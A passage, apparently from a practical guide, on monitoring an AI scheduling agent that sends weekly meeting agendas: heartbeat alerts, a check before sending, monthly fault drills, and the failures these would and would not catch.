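| Monday, 9:30 in New York | The heartbeat has arrived | The manager sends the agenda by hand |
| Tuesday, after the meeting | Someone in London confirms the time and the agenda items | Correct the agent's notes and add a check for the fault |
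| Once a month | A deliberate fault sets off each alarm | Repair the alarm before relying on it again |

On 19 October, the test calendar would return only twenty events, so the agent would stop before booking over the client call. On 26 October, the tools would pass their tests, but the program would catch the wrong London time before the email went out. If the model's vendor had paused the account, the missing heartbeat would alert the manager by 9:30.

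If a commercial agent doesn't let its owner run a program between two of its steps, the manager could have the agent save the agenda as a draft and let a separate program check and send it. If the manager has time to set up only two parts of the plan, they should choose the heartbeat and the check before sending, because together they cover missing agendas and the most harmful wrong ones.

The programs would still miss a change that nobody entered in the calendar, such as a meeting moved by phone. The office would find out on Tuesday, when some people didn't turn up.
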